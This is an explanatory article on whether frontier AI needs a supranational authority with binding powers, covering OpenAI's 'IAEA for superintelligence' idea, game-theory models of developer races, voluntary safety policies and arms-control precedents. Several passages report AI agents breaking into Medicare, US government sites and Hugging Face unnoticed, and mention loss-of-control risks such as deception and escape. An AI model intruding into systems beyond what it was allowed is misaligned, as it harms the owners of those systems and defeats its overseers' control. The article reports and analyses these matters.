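# Whether advanced AI needs a supranational authority with real powers, and whether the EU, NATO or another existing body could become one

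## What a supranational body is and what powers it could have

A supranational body is an organisation that can take decisions binding on its member states, or directly on companies, without each state's consent to each decision. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and the heads of AI companies have proposed international authorities for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these proposals call for a supranational body, but none has been created. Supporters argue that national governments cannot control the technology separately. Sceptics call the idea unnecessary, unattainable or dangerous. The two sides disagree about whether the world needs such a body and whether an existing organisation, such as the European Union (EU), NATO or the United Nations (UN), could take on the role.

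### Frontier AI and its dangers

Most of the proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, explains that a general-purpose model can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, making images or programming. It is harder to say where the frontier begins. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines it by capability alone, with no fixed threshold of model size or compute. Compute means the calculations that go into training or running a model, and also the chips that perform them. This definition suits researchers, but a licensing rule needs a threshold, and any authority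 over frontier AI would have to keep changing it.

Companies build nearly all of these models, chiefly in the United States and China. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, industry produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, and 59 notable models came from the United States and 35 from China. Fewer developers work at the frontier, which is a narrower class. The American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Alibaba. The two countries' best models are close in quality. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), DeepSeek briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, and the American lead was 2.7% in March 2026.

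The hardware is more concentrated than the models. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. An international authority would therefore have few parties to supervise, which ought to make its work easier, but their home states are rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training time for several of their largest systems, so an outside body could not do its job using published information alone.

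Misuse is the first reason AI is an international matter. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks. They also report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop biological weapons.

A second danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Qiao and colleagues place this among the catastrophic and existential risks, along with deception and self-replication. They acknowledge that nobody yet understands well what conditions would trigger such an event. They count misuse among the risks that have already done considerable harm. The case for international control therefore rests on a record of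 incidents for misuse, but mostly on forecasts for loss of control.

Neither danger stays in the country where it starts. An attacker in one country can use a model trained by a company in a second to attack a third. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI tools, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents, can move around the world and leave very little trace. National preparations are limited. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

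### Supranational and intergovernmental organisations

Nearly every international organisation is intergovernmental, meaning that its member states keep the final say, usually by consensus or veto. *International Authority* (Hooghe and colleagues, 2017) quotes the political scientist Ernst Haas's classic 1958 description, in which national delegates act on instructions from home and usually decide unanimously, assisted by a central secretariat with minimal powers.

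The UN General Assembly is an intergovernmental organ, though it votes by majority. In late 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons. Nabil reports in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that five states, including India and Russia, voted against it and eight, including China, abstained. The resolution was not binding, so India and Russia remained as free to build such weapons as before.

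A supranational organisation has three distinguishing features. A majority can bind the members it outvotes. Its rules apply directly to companies and individuals, without national parliaments first having to turn them into law. Its decision-makers are independent of governments and accept no instructions from them.

The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, was the first organisation whose founders deliberately made it supranational. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed its treaty in Paris on 18 April 1951. The treaty put an executive called the High Authority in charge of the six countries' coal and steel. Its members did not represent their governments. CVCE's *The signing of the ECSC Treaty* (1997), from a Luxembourg archive on European integration, describes this independence as a major breakthrough. The members decided by majority,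 and they could give an order to a steel company in the Ruhr and fine it for disobedience without the West German government being able to veto the decision. The drafters wrote the word "supranational" into Article 9. According to Hooghe and colleagues, the word appears in no later EU treaty, although scholars still use it for the EU.

Scholars disagree on how many of the marks an organisation needs. Andersson, a Swedish political scientist, found that many researchers make majority voting part of the definition while others reject it, and thought that both sides had a point. Majority voting is a mark of supranational power only where the losers must comply, which they did not have to do after the General Assembly's vote on autonomous weapons. Hooghe and colleagues avoid the yes-or-no question by measuring pooling and delegation separately across 76 organisations between 1950 and 2010. Pooling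 means that states give up their individual vetoes and decide together by vote. Delegation means that states hand decisions to officials or judges who do not represent them, and an organisation can have a lot of it with little pooling, or the reverse.

If governments pooled their powers in an AI authority, they would still make the decisions, and some would be voting on their own countries' leading companies. If they delegated those powers, experts would decide instead. The experts could judge a model on its merits, but they would be unelected.

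States join even the strongest supranational organisation by consent, signing and ratifying its founding treaty, and they may be able to leave. As members, they give up the right to consent to each later decision. Hooghe and colleagues therefore distinguish authority from sovereignty, because an organisation can have authority over a state that retains the legal right to leave. The United Kingdom, for example, was bound by EU law for decades and then left.

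### The six powers

How a body makes decisions does not determine how much it can do. A fully independent commission that can only write reports has less effect on companies than a committee of diplomats that can close a laboratory. The powers proposed for an AI authority can be ranked in six levels, from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the body may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To advise | Gather evidence and report on it | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for governments |
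| To set standards | Write common rules for states to adopt | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for air travel |
| To inspect | Visit sites and check records | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons |
| To license or forbid | Allow or stop a particular act before it happens | The European Commission, the EU's executive, approves or forbids large company mergers |
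| To punish | Impose a penalty for a breach | The European Commission fines companies that break competition law |
| To own or run the technology | Take the dangerous activity into its own hands | The Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946, would have put dangerous atomic activities under an international authority |

The weakest international bodies produce findings that governments can ignore. The literature review *International AI Institutions* notes that the IPCC's motto is to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". Governments accept the IPCC's findings partly because the findings don't oblige them to do anything. International standards are harder to ignore. An airline may lose access to foreign airports if its home country ignores ICAO's safety rules. But a government that cannot or will not meet an ICAO standard can opt out by notifying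 ICAO of the difference.

"Real powers" means the upper part of the scale: inspection without case-by-case consent, licensing, punishment and ownership. Inspection counts only if inspectors don't need permission for each visit, because otherwise the host can control what they see. States agree in advance to the IAEA's inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, so routine visits don't need a new negotiation. But the IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation and cannot itself fine a state or a company.

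EU merger control is an example of licensing by a supranational body. In February 2019 the European Commission forbade the train makers Siemens and Alstom to combine their rail businesses. The governments of Germany and France, the EU's two most powerful members, had backed the merger and disagreed with the decision, but the companies still had to drop the deal. An AI authority with the same power could forbid an American or Chinese company to train or release a model, even if the company's own government objected. Many supporters want an authority to have this power, but it is also the main reason sceptics doubt that either government would ever sign a treaty creating one.

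Ownership differs in kind from the five other powers because the body would replace companies, at least for the dangerous part of the work, instead of supervising them. It would need its own scientists, data centres and security, and it would hold the technology that made people afraid.

### How the idea entered public debate in 2023

Researchers had discussed international institutions for AI for years, and in 2018 France and Canada were already planning a panel modelled on the IPCC. The idea of a stronger body reached the general public through OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 22 May 2023, three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short essay, *Governance of superintelligence*. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The founders thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would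 exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

OpenAI's 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence" argued that the world would probably need something like "an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict how widely they were deployed. Tracking compute and energy use would help the authority find these projects. Companies could voluntarily adopt parts of the scheme first, and individual countries could then implement it before any agency existed.

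On the scale of six, this proposal extends from inspection into licensing. Its licensing power goes beyond its model, the IAEA, which does not decide which reactors a country may switch on. The proposal does not include fines. It touches on ownership only where OpenAI's founders mention, as one way to coordinate the leading developers, a joint project of major governments that existing efforts would become part of. Models below the threshold would need no licence or audit, and the authority would not decide questions such as what an AI may say. The founders considered the risks of 2023 systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, so OpenAI was asking for strict control of future products and light treatment of the ones it was selling.

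Guterres lent his support three weeks later, on 12 June. He told reporters that the alarm about generative AI was "loudest from the developers who designed it" (*Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, 2023). *UN chief terrified of AI becoming a ‘monster’ of hate and lies* (Lederer, 2023) reports that he would look favourably on a new UN agency for AI and suggested the IAEA as a model because it is "knowledge-based and has some regulatory powers". The Australian broadcaster SBS reported his caveat that only member states could create such an agency; the Secretary-General can only recommend one.

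By 18 July, when the Security Council held its first debate on AI, the proposal had already become vaguer. Guterres now welcomed calls for a UN entity inspired by the IAEA, which inspects, ICAO, which sets standards, or the IPCC, which advises. A government could back an "AI agency" on these terms without conceding any real power. Nabil writes that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, preferred a different model, CERN, the European laboratory where states collaborate on particle physics and which has no regulatory role.

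Nabil, who works at a Washington think tank, soon objected that the nuclear comparison is misleading. Atomic energy depends on reactors, fissile material and secret knowledge, mostly controlled by states, whereas data, algorithms and expertise in AI are much easier to obtain and private firms lead the field. Governments also broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful, but not about the long-term risks of AI. The point about easy access holds better for ordinary AI than for frontier AI, which requires enormous numbers of chips from very few suppliers, but the point about disagreement applies to both.

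Less than a year after OpenAI's essay, the search for a single institution had faded, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper predicted a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping organisations with no one in charge. It considered AI as a whole, including discrimination, unemployment and poor countries' access to the technology, and no single agency could plausibly handle all of that. OpenAI's founders had asked for a much narrower authority, covering only a few extremely capable systems, which could exist alongside a patchwork for everything else.

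Those who want an authority must choose between founding a new body and changing the mandate of an existing one (the tasks and powers its founding treaty gives it). *International AI Institutions* collects 49 proposals for new bodies, based on seven models. It also warns that states have recently tended to extend existing norms and institutions, and that enthusiasts who point to organisations from earlier decades often underestimate how much has changed since governments set them up.

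## The argument that only a body with binding powers can control AI development

The case for an authority with real powers rests mainly on an argument about competition. It works even if AI companies are neither reckless nor dishonest, so long as restraint is costly and each developer minds falling behind. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone shares the danger of frontier AI, while the gain from leading goes to the leader.
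2. One developer that refuses restraint can undo everyone else's.
3. National laws stop at borders.
4. Voluntary promises yield under competition.
5. So someone must be able to bind all the leading developers.

All four premises are empirical, but the evidence for them is uneven. Companies have made and revised enough promises for anyone to check how well they keep them, while the size of the shared danger is still largely a matter of forecasts. The conclusion is also more modest than what many supporters claim, because "someone" could mean a supranational body or two governments that each bind their own companies.

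### Shared danger, private gain and borders

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public illustrates how shareholders would collect the gains from AI while the whole world bears the risk. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that about 80 of the 261 pages in the company's prospectus cover risk factors, including catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, while the company seeks a valuation above $2 trillion. Customers also benefit from a good model, whoever makes it, and courts can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes. OpenAI, for example, faces a class action over a break-in by its AI agents, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But no court can make a company pay the full cost of a disaster if that cost exceeds what the company is worth.

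Governments also want to lead in AI. President Donald Trump described AI as a race between the United States and China with a winner, a loser and no "second place", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, claims that one refuser can undo everyone else's restraint. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. How far the claim holds depends on the danger. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one unguarded model, however careful the other developers are. Partial restraint still helps to prevent accidents, because each developer that tests its systems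 carefully removes one possible source of them. The refuser must also be near the frontier, since a company several years behind can undo very little. At present a refuser could easily be that close, because little separates the best American and Chinese models.

An incident in Australia shows the limits of national law. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, the country's public health system. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox. Australian courts may be able to deal with the break-in after the fact, but Australian regulators had no say in how OpenAI, an American company, trained or monitored the agent.

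### A one-round model of the race

A simple model from game theory shows how competition can lead developers to race even when everyone would prefer restraint. Two developers, A and B, each choose once whether to race or to hold back, which means accepting costly safety measures or delays. The numbers rate how good each outcome is for a developer, counting both profit and danger, and are illustrative rather than measured. In each cell, A's result comes first.

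| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is one point better for A either way, and B is in the same position. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises does not help, because a developer that trusts its rival's promise can still get 4 instead of 3 by breaking its own. The result depends on there being a single round, since rivals that meet repeatedly can retaliate against each other.

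A body that detects a breach with probability p and imposes a penalty F, measured in the same points, changes these payoffs. A developer that races now expects to lose p × F. If its rival holds back, racing yields 4 − pF and holding back yields 3. If its rival races, racing yields 1 − pF and holding back yields 0. In both cases, holding back is as good as racing when pF equals 1 and better when pF is higher. For holding back to be at least as good, the penalty must therefore be at least 2 if p = 0.5, and at least 10 if inspectors catch only one breach in ten.

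Under the formula, a body can partly make up for poor detection with heavier penalties, or the reverse, but both have limits. Even if inspectors catch every breach, the penalty must be at least 1 point. The penalty cannot exceed what the offender has to lose or what the body can collect. If that limit is 5 points, inspectors must catch at least one breach in five. If the body cannot detect breaches or cannot penalise them, the race goes on as before.

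A fine may be impossible to collect once the offender has built an AI system far stronger than anyone else's. This is a reason to prefer licensing beforehand to punishment afterwards.

The more valuable a lead in AI turns out to be, the stronger the body has to be. The 1 in the condition is the gain from cheating, the difference between 4 and 3. If racing alone were worth 14, the gain would be 11, and a body with an even chance of detecting cheating would need a penalty of 22.

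Greater danger can have the opposite effect. Suppose each developer believes that racing would endanger itself as well as everyone else, so that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4. Each then does better to hold back if its rival holds back (3 against 2) and to race if its rival races (1 against 0). Both would hold back if each could be sure the other would too. They would need ways to check that the other side keeps the agreement, but hardly any punishment. The warning that superintelligence would destroy its own makers therefore supports the case for a weaker authority, provided that the makers believe it.

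### The record of voluntary restraint

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which promised to pause development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, citing a "collective action problem". It split its policy into measures it would take regardless of its rivals and measures it recommended for the whole industry. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company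 could slow down alone without regulation.

This is the best evidence that companies give up promises under competition, though it is not clear-cut. The pledge was always conditional. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same danger level without equivalent ones. They had already thought it unlikely that the company would pause, and they note that it kept all its existing protections. Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest security measures were probably impossible without help from governments.

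Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises worthless. In any case, a company can rewrite its own rules whenever it likes, and Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy by 26 May.

Voluntary restraint has worked better where it put little burden on developers. In May 2025 Anthropic activated filters and other protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and it found the burden reasonable. Some other companies introduced similar filters. The model predicts this pattern, because a developer gains little by dropping a safeguard that places almost no burden on it.

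The old policy also had a flaw that an international authority could easily repeat. Williams and Freund explain that a company had an incentive not to declare that its model had reached a dangerous level, because declaring it would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. An international authority would have to do its own testing, because relying on companies' declarations would create the same incentive.

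Part of the new policy looks more hopeful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it promises to delay its most capable models until its safeguards match theirs. It also promises to delay if it has a clear lead and cannot yet show that it has contained the risk itself. A developer in the prisoner's dilemma would break the first promise, since it would gain most by racing while the others held back. Anthropic is presenting itself as a developer that would hold back if it were sure of its rivals. If that is true of all the leading developers, which nobody has yet had the chance to test, inspection would achieve a good deal without fines.

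Besides the break-in at Medicare, Görgen lists three other incidents involving OpenAI that summer. Its agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates capital markets. In July they hacked Hugging Face, the largest platform for open AI models, and on 20 September there was another intrusion, weeks after the company had announced new safeguards. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered the intrusions into the government websites, which OpenAI had not noticed.

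These incidents are evidence of poor control over agents, but they do not themselves show that competition caused it. The link to competition comes from a New York Times report that Görgen cites. Months before the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI employees warned management that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during testing, and were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. OpenAI's failure to notice what its agents were doing matters at least as much for the design of an authority, because an inspector who relies on a developer's records will miss whatever the developer missed.

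By September several executives were asking for a slower pace. Rugaber and colleagues describe Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the most outspoken advocates of a slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company was "pacing" its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model. The day before he said this, OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. At the UN Security Council, both men also appealed for international cooperation. People caught in the dilemma would call for joint restraint while racing on separately, as these companies did. OpenAI's halted release shows that a company can still stop on its own for a while, but a company loses much less by delaying one product than by giving up its lead.

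### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI arm is xAI, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and for unintended hacking, assign an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, engage an independent external auditor, and have a committee of its own board receive the reports.

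Trump called the accord "morally binding". Under its terms, no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. US House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for a company that broke the agreement but, as Görgen notes, did not say what they would be. Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the industry.

The administration has since set some deadlines for the pledges. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the six companies agreed with a federal task force to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

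*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, defends the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. External auditors may find problems that a company has missed, and a bad report might alarm directors and investors. In the model's terms, the accord could raise p a little, at least for each company's own board. But F would still be no more than a loss of reputation, and only if the bad report got out. The accord also binds nobody in China. Its signatories allowed that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

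Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing a joint Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. According to Görgen, one of its planned tasks is to define how companies should report incidents. It could write good rules, since its members know the technology best. But it would depend on the firms it was meant to restrain, and a firm that disliked a ruling could presumably leave.

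### Few leaders and national laws

Some sceptics accept that promises are weak but still see no need for a new authority. They argue that there are so few leading developers that governments can deal with them directly. The White House got six companies to sign one document at a single lunch. The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, can also talk to each other. Rugaber and colleagues report that the two agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September.

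Having few parties makes an agreement easier to negotiate but does not remove the temptation to break it. In the model, restraint fails even with only two players. Trump gave the leading country's view when he explained why he had not wanted to cooperate much with China: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

Binding national laws are a more serious alternative. The United States and China are home to nearly all frontier developers, and each already has courts, police and the power to close a company down. Domestic regulators could therefore detect and punish violations without a treaty. Anthropic points out that California, New York and the EU have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. These rules are legally binding, though they fall well short of licensing.

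National laws can also affect foreign companies by limiting their access to the market. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, called on every country to license AI systems both before development and before release, make executives criminally liable, and shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. The campaigner Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to ban superintelligence. Shutting a company out of a market would hurt it if it sells worldwide, although a single small country has little leverage. It would do nothing about models that companies use only internally or that governments develop for their own purposes.

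Even with national laws, governments can face the same dilemma as companies. If the United States restrains its developers and China does not, American leaders will fear getting the 0 in the table. National laws could still suffice if one country were so far ahead that it could slow down alone without being overtaken, or if both passed similar laws and could check each other's compliance. The second arrangement is close to an international agreement, though it needs no central authority. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the relevant developers. If this takes the form of national regulation, the company wants countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a "race to the bottom".

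For now, domestic politics, rather than national borders, keeps the United States from binding its own companies. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. A government that will not pass such a law seems even less likely to give an international body the same power, and Trump told the UN in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic really believes in the collective action problem, it ought to push harder for regulation than it does. A supporter of an international body can answer that some governments might refuse a law that binds only their own companies but accept one that also binds their rivals. That is possible, but the current objection in Washington is to restraint of any kind. Trump promised on the day of the accord that he would "never stifle" the technology.

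### Whether the danger is overstated

If the danger is small, the argument fails at its first step, however fierce the competition. If two racing developers would get 3.5 each instead of 1, racing is still the best choice for each, but an authority that enforced mutual restraint would now make both worse off. Most industries work like this, and governments encourage competition in them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species with its own aims. After the incidents of summer 2026, Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, also rejected the idea that AI systems were going rogue, but accepted that they still pose risks.

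The summer's incidents settle only part of this dispute. They prove that agents can break into outside systems without anyone at the company intending it or noticing, but not that agents could escape control permanently. Permanent escape is the danger that would best justify an authority with the power to forbid. A body meant only to deal with incidents on the summer's scale would need powers to demand disclosure and to inspect, and perhaps to fine, but would hardly need the power to stop research.

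### Institutional reform and resilience

Other critics accept that AI is changing the world but doubt that controlling its development is the best defence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects on society depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. For example, an AI system may design a drug in a day, but the clinical trials still take years. Governments and other institutions therefore have more influence over the outcome than they would if a superintelligent system could overcome every obstacle.

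They therefore conclude that society should rely on many defences, and that the most neglected is resilience, its ability to withstand harm and recover from it. This could mean more secure software, better disease surveillance, or hospitals that can keep working when their computers fail. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think a defence that depends on keeping these models from people who would misuse them will eventually fail. They observe that some of the industry's fiercest critics share its belief that everything depends on the models' capabilities, and so concentrate on slowing the growth of those capabilities.

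Part of the disagreement concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and progress becomes explosive. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously but see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They describe these as first results and plan to repeat the tests as models improve. Models are improving so quickly that the finding is weak evidence of how much time institutions will have to adapt.

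Resilience has a political advantage over any central authority because a country can build it alone. Australia can secure its health portal without the agreement of the United States or China. Resilience also helps against criminals, hostile states and accidents, even without a treaty. In the model, it would raise the result of an unrestrained race from 1 to something closer to 3. Racing would still be each developer's best choice, but the world would lose less.

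A supporter of a central body would reply that resilience works only against harms that leave time to recover. A health service can restore its portal after an intrusion, but nobody may be able to correct an AI system that has permanently escaped control. The supporter would add that defenders need information that developers have little reason to share. Australia could not respond to the Medicare break-in until OpenAI reported it, and an authority with a right to inspect might have found out sooner. The availability of powerful models also depends partly on whether anyone restricts them, so it is odd to treat it as fixed when deciding whether to restrict them.

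The two approaches are largely compatible. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, which institutional reform needs. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, want governments to treat AI as they have treated earlier global risks, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Governments use both approaches against infectious diseases, restricting access to the most dangerous pathogens and vaccinating people. They have to choose between the two when money and political attention are short. An authority that could forbid training runs might take many years to negotiate and might never come into being, while work on resilience can start at once. Resilience deserves most of the effort if the worst harms are recoverable, but if some are not, even a modest chance of an effective authority could be worth a great deal.

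## Whether rivals can restrain each other without a central body

The race between two developers in the previous section had only one round, so a developer that cheated never faced the other's response. Governments deal with each other for decades, and each can stop cooperating if the other does. Scholars call an agreement self-enforcing if each party keeps it because a breach would lead the others to stop keeping it. If such agreements could restrain AI developers, governments would need binding promises to each other but no authority above them.

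### Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union

The best-known examples come from the Cold War. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. A joint commission discussed complaints but could not overrule either government, and either could withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice if it decided that its supreme interests were at stake. Neither had much to gain by cheating, because a superpower that built forbidden defences could expect the other to build its own, along with enough extra missiles to get through.

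The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived a serious breach. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The United States complained for six years but stayed in the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could wait because one radar, even if finished, would not have decided the Cold War.

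The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was more demanding. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

Mutual restraint failed where neither side could see what the other was doing. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when some of its scientists defected. AI is easier to monitor than biological weapons but harder than missiles. Satellites can photograph a large data centre as easily as a missile silo, but they cannot show what model a company is training inside it.

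### Whether treaties need punishment

Some scholars doubt that the threat of retaliation matters much. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), argued that states mostly keep their treaties because they want to. Governments negotiate the text themselves, so it usually suits them, and following a settled rule is easier than working out their interests each time. When they fall short, the usual reasons are vague wording, a lack of money or trained officials, or the time it takes to change an economy. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommended clearer rules, open reporting and technical help rather than sanctions, which they thought were costly and rarely worked well.

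George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance is high but argued that this is because most treaties require little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Governments tend to choose shallow treaties, so their compliance with them is poor evidence of how they would behave under a deep one. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating and the heavier the punishment needed to deter it. The 1972 American-Soviet limits on offensive missiles fit this account, since they froze launchers at roughly the numbers the two countries already had or were building.

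An agreement to slow frontier AI would be deep for the countries that lead in it, so the warning from Downs and his colleagues that deep agreements need enforcement fully applies. But the parties can carry out that enforcement themselves. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of weapons, and for most of the time it was in force, the only punishment either side could expect for cheating was the other's withdrawal. Chayes and Chayes are more useful on the many countries without frontier developers, which would have little to gain by cheating but may lack the staff to test a model or investigate an incident.

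### The race over many rounds

The numbers from the one-round race can show when retaliation is enough. Each developer, or each country, gets 3 a round if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Now suppose they play repeatedly, and each round counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before. This discount factor of 0.9 can stand for impatience, or for a one-in-ten chance after each round that the relationship ends.

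Suppose too that each side holds back until the other races, and then races for ever. Keeping the deal yields 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30. A breach yields 4 at once and then 1 a round after the rival retaliates. With the same discounting, that is 4 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 4 + 9 = 13. Cheating is now much worse than keeping the deal, although it was the best choice in the one-round game.

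The calculation changes if a breach has some chance, q, of giving the side that cheats a permanent lead worth 4 a round.

| A's choice and its result | First round | Each later round | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal, and so does B | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| A breaches it and B retaliates | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| A breaches it and gains a permanent lead | 4 | 4 | 40 |

A breach is then worth 40q + 13(1 − q), or 13 + 27q, which is less than 30 as long as q is below 17/27, about 0.63. In that range, the two sides can restrain each other without a higher authority. If q is higher, each side does better by cheating and knows that the other does too.

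The threshold depends on the invented payoffs and is not an estimate for AI. It falls if breaches are hard to detect. If the rival needs five rounds to notice a breach, one that fails to win is worth about 22 instead of 13, and the deal holds only while q is below about 0.44. The threshold also falls if a permanent lead is worth more. With prompt detection and a lead worth 10 a round instead of 4, it is about 0.2.

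The case for a central body therefore grows stronger with the chance that a single breach decides the contest. In the Krasnoyarsk affair that chance was close to zero. For AI it depends on how quickly a lead grows or shrinks. If followers keep catching up within months, as Chinese developers have so far, the chance is low and rivals have time to retaliate after a breach. If AI automates AI research and a small lead grows rapidly, the chance could be high.

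A high q also limits what kind of body would help. If q is 0.8, a breach is worth 34.6, and a body that could penalize only a cheat that failed to win would need a penalty of at least 23 points. If q is 1, no later punishment makes any difference, and the earlier argument for licensing beforehand becomes decisive.

### The US-China talks of 2026

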